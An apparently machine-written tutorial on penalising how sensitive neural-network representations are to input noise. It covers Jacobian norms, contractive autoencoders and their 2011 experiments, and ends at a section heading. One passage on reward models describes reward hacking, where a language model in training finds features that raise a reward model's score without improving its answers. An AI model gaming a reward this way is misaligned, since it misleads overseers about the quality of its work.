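# Local-Invariance Regularisers: Penalising the Sensitivity of Learned Representations to Input Noise

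## Representations, noise and how sensitivity is measured

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures its errors on training examples. Engineers often add terms called regularisers to the loss to steer training towards networks with a property they want. A local-invariance regulariser raises the loss when a small change to an input changes the network's internal representation of it. The best-known example, the contractive autoencoder, dates from 2011. The idea is also relevant to two tools that developers use to oversee language models: probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, and reward models, which score its answers.

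One practical reason to penalise sensitivity is that some input changes have no bearing on the task. If a bank uses a classifier to flag attempted fraud in messages, a customer who types "acount" should get the same verdict as one who types "account". Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of networks on four image datasets and looked mostly at those that classified every training image correctly. They found that networks whose outputs reacted less to small input changes tended to do better on new images. This is a correlation, and they warn against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect the right function to be insensitive.

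Total insensitivity is useless, however. A network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly invariant, and it cannot tell a fraudster from someone asking about opening hours. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, note that a sensitivity penalty alone would lead to "a useless constant representation". Training therefore needs a second term that pulls the other way:

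loss = error on the task + λ × sensitivity

The error grows when the network discards distinctions that the task needs. The engineer chooses the number λ, which sets the weight of the sensitivity penalty relative to the error.

### Encoders and autoencoders

An encoder is a function f that maps an input x to a vector f(x), called its representation. The simplest encoder has one layer, f(x) = s(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and s is a non-linear function such as the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Deep networks stack many such layers, and the output of any layer can serve as a representation.

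An autoencoder trains an encoder f without labels by adding a second function, the decoder g, which maps the representation back to a reconstruction g(f(x)) of the input x. Training adjusts both functions to lower the reconstruction error, for instance the squared distance between x and g(f(x)). As Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) explain in *Representation Learning*, a network that merely copies its input has zero reconstruction error everywhere but has learned nothing. The older way to prevent copying was a bottleneck, a representation with fewer numbers than the input. If the representation has more numbers than the input, something else has to prevent copying, and a sensitivity penalty is one candidate.

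A 28-by-28-pixel scan of a handwritten digit consists of 784 brightness values. An encoder might turn these into 1,000 numbers, from which the decoder reconstructs the 784 values. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed values. A news article can be represented as a list of 2,000 zeros and ones, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs in the article. The encoder might turn this list into 100 numbers, from which the decoder gives every word in the vocabulary a value between 0 and 1. The error is large if "goal" occurs in the article and the decoder gives it a value near 0.

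### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output of a function with respect to every input at the point x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the representation changes when the j-th input number changes and the others stay fixed. For the digit encoder above, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 784 columns. For a small change δ of the input,

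f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so the linear approximation is exact as long as δ does not switch any unit on or off (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*). If δ does switch a unit, the Jacobian at the new point may be quite different.

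Singular values make the Jacobian's 784,000 entries easier to interpret. The Jacobian maps the sphere of all input changes of length 1 to an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …. Each singular value σₖ has a corresponding input direction vₖ. To first order, a small step of length t along vₖ moves the representation by σₖ × t, so the encoder triples the length of the step if σₖ is 3 and the representation stays the same if σₖ is 0.

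These directions often correspond to recognisable changes in the input. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments that extracted the most sensitive directions from autoencoders trained on digits, images and text documents. For digits and images, the directions looked like small shifts or rotations, and for documents, like swapping one word for another on the same theme. The output of such an encoder changes much more when a digit shifts slightly to the left than when grey speckle of the same magnitude is added.

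### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Two norms summarise the singular values, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁.

The Frobenius norm measures average sensitivity, and Novak and colleagues give the short derivation. Add Gaussian noise δ to the input, with an independent draw of mean 0 and variance s² for every input number. The squared length of the resulting change, Jδ, is a sum of products of the form Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ δⱼ δₖ. If j and k differ, the draws are independent and the product averages to zero. If they are the same, δⱼ² averages to s². What remains is

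average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ s² × ‖J(x)‖²,

with the Frobenius norm on the right. The formula concerns the average of the squared change, which is why penalties usually use the squared norm. A loss term proportional to it is a Jacobian penalty.

The spectral norm measures worst-case sensitivity. A small step of length t moves the representation by at most about σ₁ × t, and a step along v₁ reaches that limit.

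Two encoders with 100 inputs each show how much the measures can differ. Encoder A has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0, while all 100 of encoder B's singular values are 0.1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per input has a typical length of 0.1, so the last two rows compare perturbations of about the same size.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √1 = 1 | √(100 × 0.01) = 1 |
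| Spectral norm | 1 | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square change under the Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest change under a perturbation of length 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Encoder B shrinks every direction equally, so accidental and chosen perturbations of the same size change its output by the same amount. Encoder A discards 99 directions and passes the remaining one at full strength. A random step lies almost entirely in the directions that A discards, and moves A's output by more than 0.03 only about once in 370 draws. Someone who knows the sensitive direction can move the output by 0.1 every time. A test with random noise would give both encoders the same average, although A's worst case is ten times B's.

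The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm never exceeds √n times the spectral norm, where n is the number of nonzero singular values. Lowering the Frobenius norm therefore also lowers an upper bound on the worst-case sensitivity, but this bound can be loose by a factor of √n, which is ten for B.

Penalising the Frobenius norm also affects a network differently from penalising the spectral norm. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) compares the two for weight matrices, where the arithmetic is the same as for Jacobians. A Frobenius penalty shrinks the matrix in all directions, so the network may lose important information about its input. A spectral penalty shrinks the matrix in the direction associated with its largest singular value and has little effect on orthogonal directions.

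Both norms depend on the scale of the representation. Halving every number in a representation and doubling the weights of the classifier that uses it halves both norms but leaves the predictions unchanged. A small Jacobian is therefore informative only when compared with the distances between representations that should stay apart. The choice of output also matters. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the network's class probabilities because the Jacobian of the raw scores behind those probabilities predicted test performance less well.

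### The Lipschitz constant

Both norms describe the network at one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, so the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The function x² has none over the whole number line, since its slope grows without limit. For a function that is differentiable everywhere, L is the least upper bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. Because it also holds for inputs that nobody has tested, researchers build robustness certificates on it.

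A drawback of the Lipschitz constant is that one steep region anywhere sets its value for the whole space. Roth and colleagues give the example of an ideal classifier that is nearly flat within each class and steep at the borders between classes. Its Lipschitz constant is large because of the borders, even if no real input falls there. Trained networks do seem to be less sensitive near data. Novak and colleagues followed closed paths through image space, some of which passed through three training digits, and found networks far less sensitive close to the digits than between them. A penalty computed at training examples acts on the regions where the data lie and gives no direct control elsewhere.

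### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Random noise, such as sensor noise, Gaussian noise or ordinary typing errors, is drawn without regard to the model. A worst-case perturbation is the one that changes the output most among all perturbations of a given size. An attacker with access to the weights can search for it by repeatedly computing which small change to the input raises the network's error fastest and taking a step in that direction. Image classifiers can resemble encoder A. They cope well with random noise, but Roth and colleagues describe a dramatic loss of accuracy under adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to mislead the network.

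The distinction is in how someone selects the change, which may itself look ordinary. A customer's typing slip is random noise. A fraudster who tries 500 misspellings and sends the one that gets through has also sent an ordinary-looking slip, but has picked it from the far tail of the distribution. Average sensitivity is the right measure for the customer's slip but a poor guide to what the fraudster can achieve.

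### What counts as a small change in text

Measuring sensitivity this way assumes that the input can change by a small amount, as when a pixel becomes one per cent brighter. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't change by one per cent. A derivative with respect to a token's number in the vocabulary has no meaning either, so penalising sensitivity to text requires deciding where to measure the change.

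One option is to perturb the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token. Embeddings are continuous, so Jacobians and norms exist. But almost every point close to an embedding belongs to no token, so a penalty there covers inputs that no user can type. A real typing error may also be a large jump in this space, since "acount" can split into more tokens than "account", and different ones. Another option is to perturb the activations, the vectors that the model computes at its inner layers. Jacobians and norms exist there too, but the perturbed vector need not correspond to any actual text.

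The remaining option is to count the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. Every edited version is a text somebody could send. But edits have no derivative, so measuring sensitivity requires running the network on both versions and comparing the results. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The payment is now approved" and "The payment is not approved" differ by one letter, yet the network's output should change. Whoever designs the penalty must therefore choose edits that preserve meaning, and cannot use a norm to identify them.

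### Probes and reward models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive statements, through the language model and record the activation vector a at a readout position, often the last token. Without changing the language model, they then fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·a + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. The margin is the score's distance from the threshold, zero. If the activations move by Δa, the score moves by w·Δa, which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖Δa‖, and the predicted label changes only if the score moves toward zero by at least the margin. Even a linear probe may be fragile if the layers beneath it turn a typing error into a large movement along w.

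A reward model is a network trained on human or machine preferences to give a score r to a model's answer. The training data usually consist of comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians also apply to sports results, links such choices to scores:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

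Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. If a stray double space raises the score of one of two equally good answers by 1, the reward model predicts that nearly three in four annotators would prefer that answer.

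Developers then use these scores to train a language model to give high-scoring answers. This training is a search, and it can find features that raise the score without improving the answer, including some that random noise would almost never produce. The result is called reward hacking. A reward model is therefore exposed to random noise through users' typing errors, and to something much closer to a worst-case perturbation through the answers of a language model in training.

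## The contractive autoencoder

Around 2010, researchers often built deep classifiers one layer at a time. They trained a layer on unlabelled examples, used its outputs as the next layer's inputs, and repeated this until the network was deep enough. Then they added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The unlabelled phase, layer-wise pre-training, was worthwhile only if it gave fine-tuning a better starting point than random weights.

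Rifai and colleagues proposed the contractive autoencoder in 2011 as a way to train such layers. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the best example of how a sensitivity penalty works, because its one-layer encoder is simple enough to analyse by hand.

### The objective and its cost

Training a contractive autoencoder means minimising

Σₓ [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J(x)‖² ],

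where the sum runs over the training examples, L is the reconstruction error and the norm is the Frobenius norm. For inputs between 0 and 1, L is often the cross-entropy, which becomes very large if the decoder gives a value near 0 to an input number that is 1. The penalty covers the encoder and leaves out the decoder, since the later classifier uses only the encoder.

For a layer of sigmoid units the penalty has a short formula. Unit i computes hᵢ = s(zᵢ), where zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. The slope of the logistic sigmoid at zᵢ is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), and zᵢ changes at the rate Wᵢⱼ when xⱼ changes. By the chain rule, the entry of the Jacobian in row i and column j is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring all the entries and adding them up gives

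‖J(x)‖² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

The network has already computed every hᵢ to reconstruct the input, so computing the penalty takes only one more pass through the weights. The computation for both the penalty and the reconstruction grows with the number of inputs times the number of units. An encoder with 784 inputs and 1,000 units has 784,000 weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that an estimate from noisy copies of the input might need as many copies as the input has dimensions, because each copy tests only one direction.

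The formula applies only to an encoder with a single layer. In a deeper encoder, the Jacobian is a product of one matrix per layer, which *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) calls cumbersome to compute. Researchers at the time mostly avoided the problem by training one layer at a time, each with its own penalty.

### Saturation

Each unit's term in the formula is the squared product of the sigmoid's slope and the length of the unit's weight vector. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by saturating the unit, which means moving it to a flat part of the sigmoid, where its output is close to 0 or 1.

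A unit whose weight vector has length 4 has a slope of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at an activation of 0.5, so its sensitivity is 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. At an activation of 0.95, the slope is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the sensitivity is 0.19. The unit's contribution to the penalty, which is the square of the sensitivity, therefore falls from 1 to 0.036. Raising the offset bᵢ by 2.94 is enough to move the unit from 0.5 to 0.95, with no change to the weights. To get the same reduction at an activation of 0.5, training would have to shorten the weight vector from 4 to 0.76.

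Larger weights can even lower the penalty. If training doubles the weights and the offset of the unit at 0.95, its activation rises to 0.997 and its sensitivity drops to 0.02, although its weight vector now has length 8. The slope becomes steeper elsewhere, so for an input that puts the unit at 0.5, the sensitivity is now 2 instead of 1. A saturated unit has low sensitivity at the training example because that example is far from the inputs where the activation changes most steeply.

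Sparse autoencoders, an older family trained to push most activations towards 0, also end up with many units on the flat left end of the sigmoid. Rifai and colleagues note that these encoders are therefore likely to be contractive, even though their objective does not explicitly penalise sensitivity. The contractive penalty is equally low at both ends of the sigmoid, so units can settle near 1 as easily as near 0.

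A linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b, cannot saturate. Its Jacobian is W at every input, so the penalty becomes λ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ², which is weight decay. A linear encoder can contract only if its weights are small, and it contracts equally at every input. With a sigmoid encoder, the contractive penalty differs from weight decay only because the sigmoid's slope varies between inputs.

### Why the encoder and decoder share weights

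The Jacobian norm depends on the scale of the representation, so an unrestricted autoencoder can make the penalty almost vanish by rescaling alone. If training multiplies the weights of a linear encoder by 0.01 and those of its decoder by 100, the reconstructions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. A sigmoid encoder can do nearly the same, because the sigmoid is almost linear around an activation of 0.5.

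Rifai and colleagues prevent this by tying the weights. The decoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the encoder's, so the decoder's weights can't grow while the encoder's shrink. If the encoder's weights shrink by a factor of 100, so do the decoder's, and the autoencoder can no longer reconstruct its input. Bengio and colleagues add that tying should make the decoder contractive as well. Anyone who applies a Jacobian penalty to another kind of network needs a comparable way to fix the scale of the representation.

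### What the reconstruction error preserves

The penalty treats all input directions alike. The reconstruction error does not, because it depends on how the training examples differ from one another. A linear autoencoder with tied weights shows how the two terms together select directions. Suppose that the inputs have a mean of zero and vary independently along several axes, with variance v along one of them. The encoder multiplies this coordinate by w and the decoder multiplies it by w again, so the reconstruction is w² times the original. The average loss for this axis is

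v(1 − w²)² + λw².

If v is greater than λ/2, the loss is lowest at w² = 1 − λ/(2v). Otherwise it is lowest at w = 0. With λ = 0.2, an axis of variance 1 gets w² = 0.9, so the encoder preserves it almost intact. An axis of variance 0.05 gets w = 0, so the encoder discards it. A larger λ raises the variance an axis needs to be kept.

A linear encoder is sensitive to the same directions at every input, whereas the directions for a sigmoid encoder depend on which units are unsaturated at that input. Row i of the Jacobian is the weight vector of unit i times the slope of its sigmoid at the input, so the rows of saturated units are close to zero and the other rows determine the directions in which the representation moves. Because a "1" and an "8" leave different units unsaturated, the encoder can be sensitive to a slight slant at the "1" and to a change in the size of the loops at the "8".

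Rifai and colleagues interpret this geometrically using the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An image of a "7" has 784 brightness values, but a few numbers, such as its position, slant and stroke width, describe most of the differences between one "7" and another. Changing these numbers slightly moves the image along the surface. Adding grey speckle moves it off the surface, into a region that contains hardly any real images. The decoder must reconstruct neighbouring images on the surface differently, so the encoder has to remain sensitive along it. The reconstruction error does not oppose contraction in the other directions.

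On this view, the Jacobian also carries information about how common different images are. The strength of contraction suggests whether real images become rare in a given direction (strong contraction) or remain common (weak contraction).

Neither term depends on the task the representation will later be used for, so the encoder preserves what varies a lot, whether or not it is relevant to that task. For example, it keeps a digit's position, which has no bearing on which digit it is, but may lose a rare and subtle feature that distinguishes fraudulent messages from ordinary ones.

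### The classification experiments

Rifai and colleagues compared the contractive autoencoder with other ways to pre-train a layer of 1,000 units. The main datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and animals). They split MNIST into 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for the final test, according to *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report on the same experiments.

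The competing methods were

- a plain autoencoder,
- an autoencoder with weight decay,
- denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy, with either Gaussian noise or masking noise that sets randomly chosen inputs to 0,
- a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model whose encoder has the same form.

All the autoencoders had sigmoid units and tied weights. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest validation error after fine-tuning. They measured the Jacobian norm and the share of saturated units before fine-tuning, and counted a unit as saturated if its activation was below 0.05 or above 0.95. The norms in the table are in units of 10⁻⁴ for MNIST and 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10.

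| Dataset | Pre-training method | Test error | Average Jacobian norm | Saturated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% |
| MNIST | Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% |
| MNIST | Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% |
| MNIST | Denoising, masking | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% |
| MNIST | Plain | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% |
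| Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | Contractive | 47.86% | 2.40 | 86% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | Denoising, masking | 49.03% | 4.85 | 81% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | Denoising, Gaussian | 54.81% | 4.94 | 20% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 55.03% | 34.9 | 23% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | Plain | 55.47% | 44.9 | 23% |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets. On MNIST, its lead over Gaussian denoising was only four mistakes in 10,000 images (1.14% against 1.18%), which chance could easily explain. Its lead over the plain autoencoder was 64 mistakes, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On the photographs, masking noise was the closest competitor, and Gaussian denoising did hardly better than weight decay. The contractive autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that it did well on both datasets, while each type of noise did well on only one.

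The saturation figures confirm that training lowered sensitivity by pushing hidden units into the flat parts of the sigmoid. But low error and low sensitivity evidently don't require saturation. On MNIST, Gaussian denoising reached nearly the same error and Jacobian norm with only 18% of its units saturated, presumably because its weights were smaller.

These error rates also come from ordinary test images. They show how useful the penalty was for pre-training, but they don't directly measure how robust the fine-tuned classifiers were to noise.

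### Does a small Jacobian go with a low error?

Rifai and colleagues write that the average Jacobian norm "strongly correlates" with the final error. In the table, the five methods tested on the photographs have the same order by norm as by error. The six methods tested on MNIST do too, except that masking noise gave a lower error than weight decay (1.57% against 1.68%) despite a higher norm (7.87 against 5.00). If norms and errors were unrelated, agreement at least this close would occur by chance about one time in 120 on each dataset.

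The sizes of the differences fit less well. On the photographs, the two denoising autoencoders had almost the same norm, 4.85 and 4.94, but their errors differed by nearly six percentage points. Average sensitivity therefore does not explain the gap between masking and Gaussian noise on this dataset. The autoencoder with weight decay had seven times the norm of the one with Gaussian noise, but its error was only 0.22 percentage points higher.

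The eleven results are also limited evidence. The same methods appear on both datasets, so the two orderings are not independent. The methods differ in many respects besides sensitivity, and the table includes each only at its best setting. A cleaner test would vary λ within the contractive autoencoder and measure the error. The correlation must reverse at some point, because a constant representation has a Jacobian norm of zero but carries no information about the input. Novak and colleagues found a similar correlation in a much broader comparison, although they measured the sensitivity of class probabilities rather than of a hidden layer.

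### Stacked layers

Rifai and colleagues built a deeper network by training a second contractive autoencoder on the outputs of the first. They tested stacks of one and two layers on seven harder problems. Five consisted of digits, some of them rotated or placed on a background of random noise or photographic patches. The other two involved telling tall rectangles from wide ones. They compared the results with published ones for three-layer networks that used other kinds of pre-training. The table gives test errors in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the two-layer stack and the best competitor.

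| Problem | Contractive, one layer | Contractive, two layers | Best three-layer competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small training set | 2.83 | 2.48 ± 0.14 | 2.84 ± 0.15 (denoising) |
| Rotated digits | 11.59 | 9.66 ± 0.26 | 9.53 ± 0.26 (denoising) |
| Digits on random noise | 13.57 | 10.90 ± 0.27 | 6.73 ± 0.22 (Boltzmann) |
| Digits on photographs | 16.70 | 15.50 ± 0.32 | 16.31 ± 0.33 (Boltzmann) |
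| Rotated digits on photographs | 48.10 | 45.23 ± 0.44 | 43.76 ± 0.43 (denoising) |
| Rectangles | 1.48 | 1.21 ± 0.10 | 1.99 ± 0.12 (denoising) |
| Rectangles on photographs | 21.86 | 21.54 ± 0.36 | 21.59 ± 0.36 (denoising) |

The additional layer lowered the error on every problem, though only slightly on the last. Rifai and colleagues conclude that their two-layer network beat the best three-layer network on the majority of the datasets. Its error was lower on four of the seven, but on rectangles with photographic backgrounds the difference was 0.05 points, far inside the confidence intervals. A stricter count therefore gives three clear wins, two ties and two clear losses, which is still a good result for a network with one layer fewer.

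Of the datasets on which the contractive autoencoder did worse, digits with a random noise background are the most surprising, because the method is designed to ignore small perturbations. Its error was 10.90%, against 6.73% for the stack of Boltzmann machines. A possible explanation is that the contractive penalty removes only variation that is absent from the training data or small in them, whereas the noise here is large, fills every training image and differs from one to the next. The autoencoder has to encode this noise to reconstruct the images, so the reconstruction term counteracts the penalty and preserves the noise along with the digit.

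### Contraction at a distance and in different directions

The Jacobian norm measures an encoder's sensitivity only very close to an input. To measure contraction further away, Rifai and colleagues picked an image from the validation set and a random point at distance r from it, then divided the distance between their representations by r. They averaged this contraction ratio over many pairs and plotted it against r.

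The ratio fell steadily as r grew for the plain autoencoder, weight decay, masking noise and the Boltzmann machine. It fell because sigmoid outputs saturate. They lie between 0 and 1, so two representations with 1,000 units can never be more than about 32 apart, however distant the inputs. The contractive autoencoder's ratio first rose, peaked at about the largest distance between two training examples, and then fell. Gaussian denoising was the only other method whose ratio did not fall steadily. The contractive encoder is therefore flatter near real images than at moderate distances from them, whereas an encoder that contracted equally everywhere would only rescale its inputs. A second layer extended the flat region and moved the peak to larger distances.

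The researchers drew the points at random, so these curves measure average sensitivity and do not show the worst direction at a given distance.

The singular values of the Jacobian measure the encoder's sensitivity in different directions. On the grey-scale photographs, the contractive autoencoder had the fewest large singular values and the steepest drop after them. The denoising autoencoder came next, and the spectra of the ordinary autoencoders, with or without weight decay, were not comparably concentrated. Most of the contractive encoder's sensitivity lies in a few directions, as expected if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. The small singular values are not exactly zero, so choosing the number of dimensions requires judgement.

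A steep spectrum shows that the encoder is most sensitive to a few directions, but not that real images vary along them. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012) tested this more directly in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*. They generated images from a two-layer contractive stack by repeatedly adding noise to the representation and decoding the result. When they added more noise in the directions the Jacobian identified as sensitive, they obtained varied and recognisable digits and faces. Equal noise in all directions worked much worse. On a numerical measure of how well the samples matched unseen test images, the contractive stack beat a two-layer stack of Boltzmann machines on faces but lost to it on digits. Real images do appear to vary along the sensitive directions, at least on these datasets.

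Because its spectrum is concentrated, a contractive encoder is more like encoder A in the earlier comparison than encoder B. It can therefore suppress random noise and still respond strongly to a perturbation along a direction it preserves.

### Penalising curvature

The contractive penalty constrains the slope at a training example, but the slope may change quickly nearby. The earlier unit, with a weight vector of length 4 and an activation of 0.95, has a sensitivity of 0.19. Moving the input by 0.5 directly against the weight vector reduces z by 2, which lowers the activation to 0.72 and raises the sensitivity to 0.81, more than four times its original value.

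Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, therefore added a penalty on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian itself changes. The collection of all second derivatives is the Hessian. For an encoder with 784 inputs and 1,000 units it has about 615 million entries, far too many to compute for every example. Random sampling avoids the problem. The added term is

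γ × average of ‖J(x) − J(x + ε)‖²,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate and γ sets the weight of the term. For small ε, the change in the Jacobian is approximately the Hessian applied to ε. By the same argument as for average sensitivity, the average is about σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives. In practice each training step draws random noise, computes the Jacobian at the clean and noisy points, and penalises the difference.

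In a ReLU encoder, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the slope matrix changes only at the borders between linear regions. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) shows that the penalty then acts on the difference between the slope matrices of neighbouring regions.

The higher-order paper reports that its representations initialised deep networks significantly better than those of earlier methods, and beat the best previous results on several datasets. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 2,000 units, pre-trained in this way, had a test error of 1.04%. The original contractive autoencoder's 1.14% came from a single layer of 1,000 units, so the improvement can't be credited to the Hessian term alone.

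### The manifold tangent classifier

The directions to which a contractive encoder remains sensitive are often ones that a classifier should ignore. Shifting a digit by half a pixel changes the image, and the encoder has to register this for the sake of reconstruction, but the digit is still the same. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, turned this observation into a training method, also in 2011:

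1. Train a stack of higher-order contractive autoencoders without labels.
2. At every training example, compute the Jacobian of the top layer with respect to the input and store the input directions with the largest singular values. These are the tangent directions, which point along the presumed surface of the data.
3. Add an output layer and fine-tune the network on labelled examples, with a penalty on the sensitivity of its output in the stored directions.

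For an output o and a set of stored directions u, the penalty is the sum of ‖(∂o/∂x)u‖² over all u. The autoencoder learns these directions, whereas in tangent propagation, an older technique that uses the same formula, an engineer has to specify them by hand, for instance as small shifts and rotations. The method assumes that different classes lie on separate surfaces, so that a small step along a surface leaves the class unchanged.

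On the full MNIST training set, with 15 directions per example, the error fell from 1.04% to 0.81%. The tangent penalty probably caused the drop, since both figures come from the same pre-trained stack. The previous record for methods without built-in knowledge of images was 0.95%, the same as the error of a basic convolutional network, which has such knowledge built into its structure.

The advantage persisted when the researchers pre-trained on all the images but fine-tuned on only a few labels:

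| Labelled examples | Plain neural network | Contractive pre-training | With tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81% | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 11.44% | 6.3% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 6.04% | 3.22% | 2.57% |

With 100 labels, most of the gain over the plain network comes from pre-training. The tangent penalty adds a smaller improvement in every row. On a large dataset of forest types described by cartographic measurements, the method had an error of 3.13%, compared with 3.46% for the best earlier method.

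In a simpler experiment, Rifai and colleagues classified inputs by their nearest neighbours among 1,000 labelled examples. Allowing each input to move along its tangent directions before measuring distances raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.7% on MNIST, from 25.4% to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.2% to 71.0% on the forest data. Measuring distances between a contractive autoencoder's representations instead of between raw inputs raised accuracy to 90.6% on MNIST but slightly reduced it on the other two datasets.

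The assumption about classes needs more caution with text. In news articles, the tangent directions represent word changes that rarely alter the general topic, which was the label in that collection. Such changes could easily alter a label that depends on one word, such as whether a bank approved or declined a payment.

Stacking another ordinary contractive layer does not remove the unwanted sensitivity. Rifai and colleagues explain in their 2012 paper on sampling that the upper layer has to reconstruct the lower layer's outputs. These outputs vary most in the directions that a classifier should ignore, so the upper layer has to preserve that variation. The researchers added a term that penalises changes in the upper layer when the lower layer's output moves along its sensitive directions. In facial expression recognition, this reduced the error from 23.73% for the ordinary two-layer stack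 to 21.78%. Convolutional networks, whose structure tolerates small shifts, had an error of 17.6%. The term also worsens reconstruction, because the representation loses information about position and shape that another task might need.

### What became of layer-wise pre-training

Layer-wise pre-training was already losing favour in 2012. *Learning Two-Layer Contractive Encodings* (2012) argues that greedy initialisation, which optimises each layer without regard to those above it, may give fine-tuning a bad starting point. It also notes that Cireşan and colleagues had recently obtained top results on several image datasets without pre-training. They used convolutional networks, added transformed copies of the training images, and combined the predictions of several networks.

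Training all layers together from random weights soon became the normal way to build an image classifier. Developers of language models still speak of pre-training, but use the term for training the complete network on a large body of text before adapting it to particular uses. The records of 2011 therefore have little bearing on current practice. They show that a sensitivity penalty could improve small sigmoid networks when good starting weights were hard to obtain.

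The penalty remained in use after the training procedure for which Rifai and colleagues designed it had declined. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) applied it layer by layer in supervised networks to make them more robust, rather than to find better initial weights. Introductions to autoencoders still cover the original method, and *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) lists it as a variant suited to applications that need stable representations.

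## Training on noisy or altered copies of the input

The contractive autoencoder computes its penalty from a formula for the Jacobian of a single layer. Adding random noise to the input gives a similar penalty for a network of any depth, with no need to compute a Jacobian. Each training step runs the network on an example and a slightly noisy copy of it, then adds the squared distance between the two representations to the loss.

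### The noise-to-Jacobian identity

The earlier formula for average sensitivity is only the leading part of a longer expression. For Gaussian noise ε with mean 0 and variance σ² in every coordinate (a plain σ is the size of the noise, whereas singular values have a subscript),

average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² = σ²‖J(x)‖² + terms in σ⁴ and higher powers.

The σ³ term vanishes because odd powers of symmetric noise average to zero. The σ⁴ term depends on the second and third derivatives, so it is small if the slopes hardly change near x.

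We can check this with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁²) at the point (1, 2). The rows of the Jacobian are (2, 1) and (2, 0), so its squared Frobenius norm is 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 9. Adding noise (ε₁, ε₂) to the input changes the outputs by 2ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂ and 2ε₁ + ε₁². The expected sum of the squares of these changes is exactly 9σ² + 4σ⁴.

| Noise σ | Jacobian term, 9σ² | Exact average, 9σ² + 4σ⁴ | Share missed by the Jacobian term |
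|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0904 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 31% |

### Noise in supervised training

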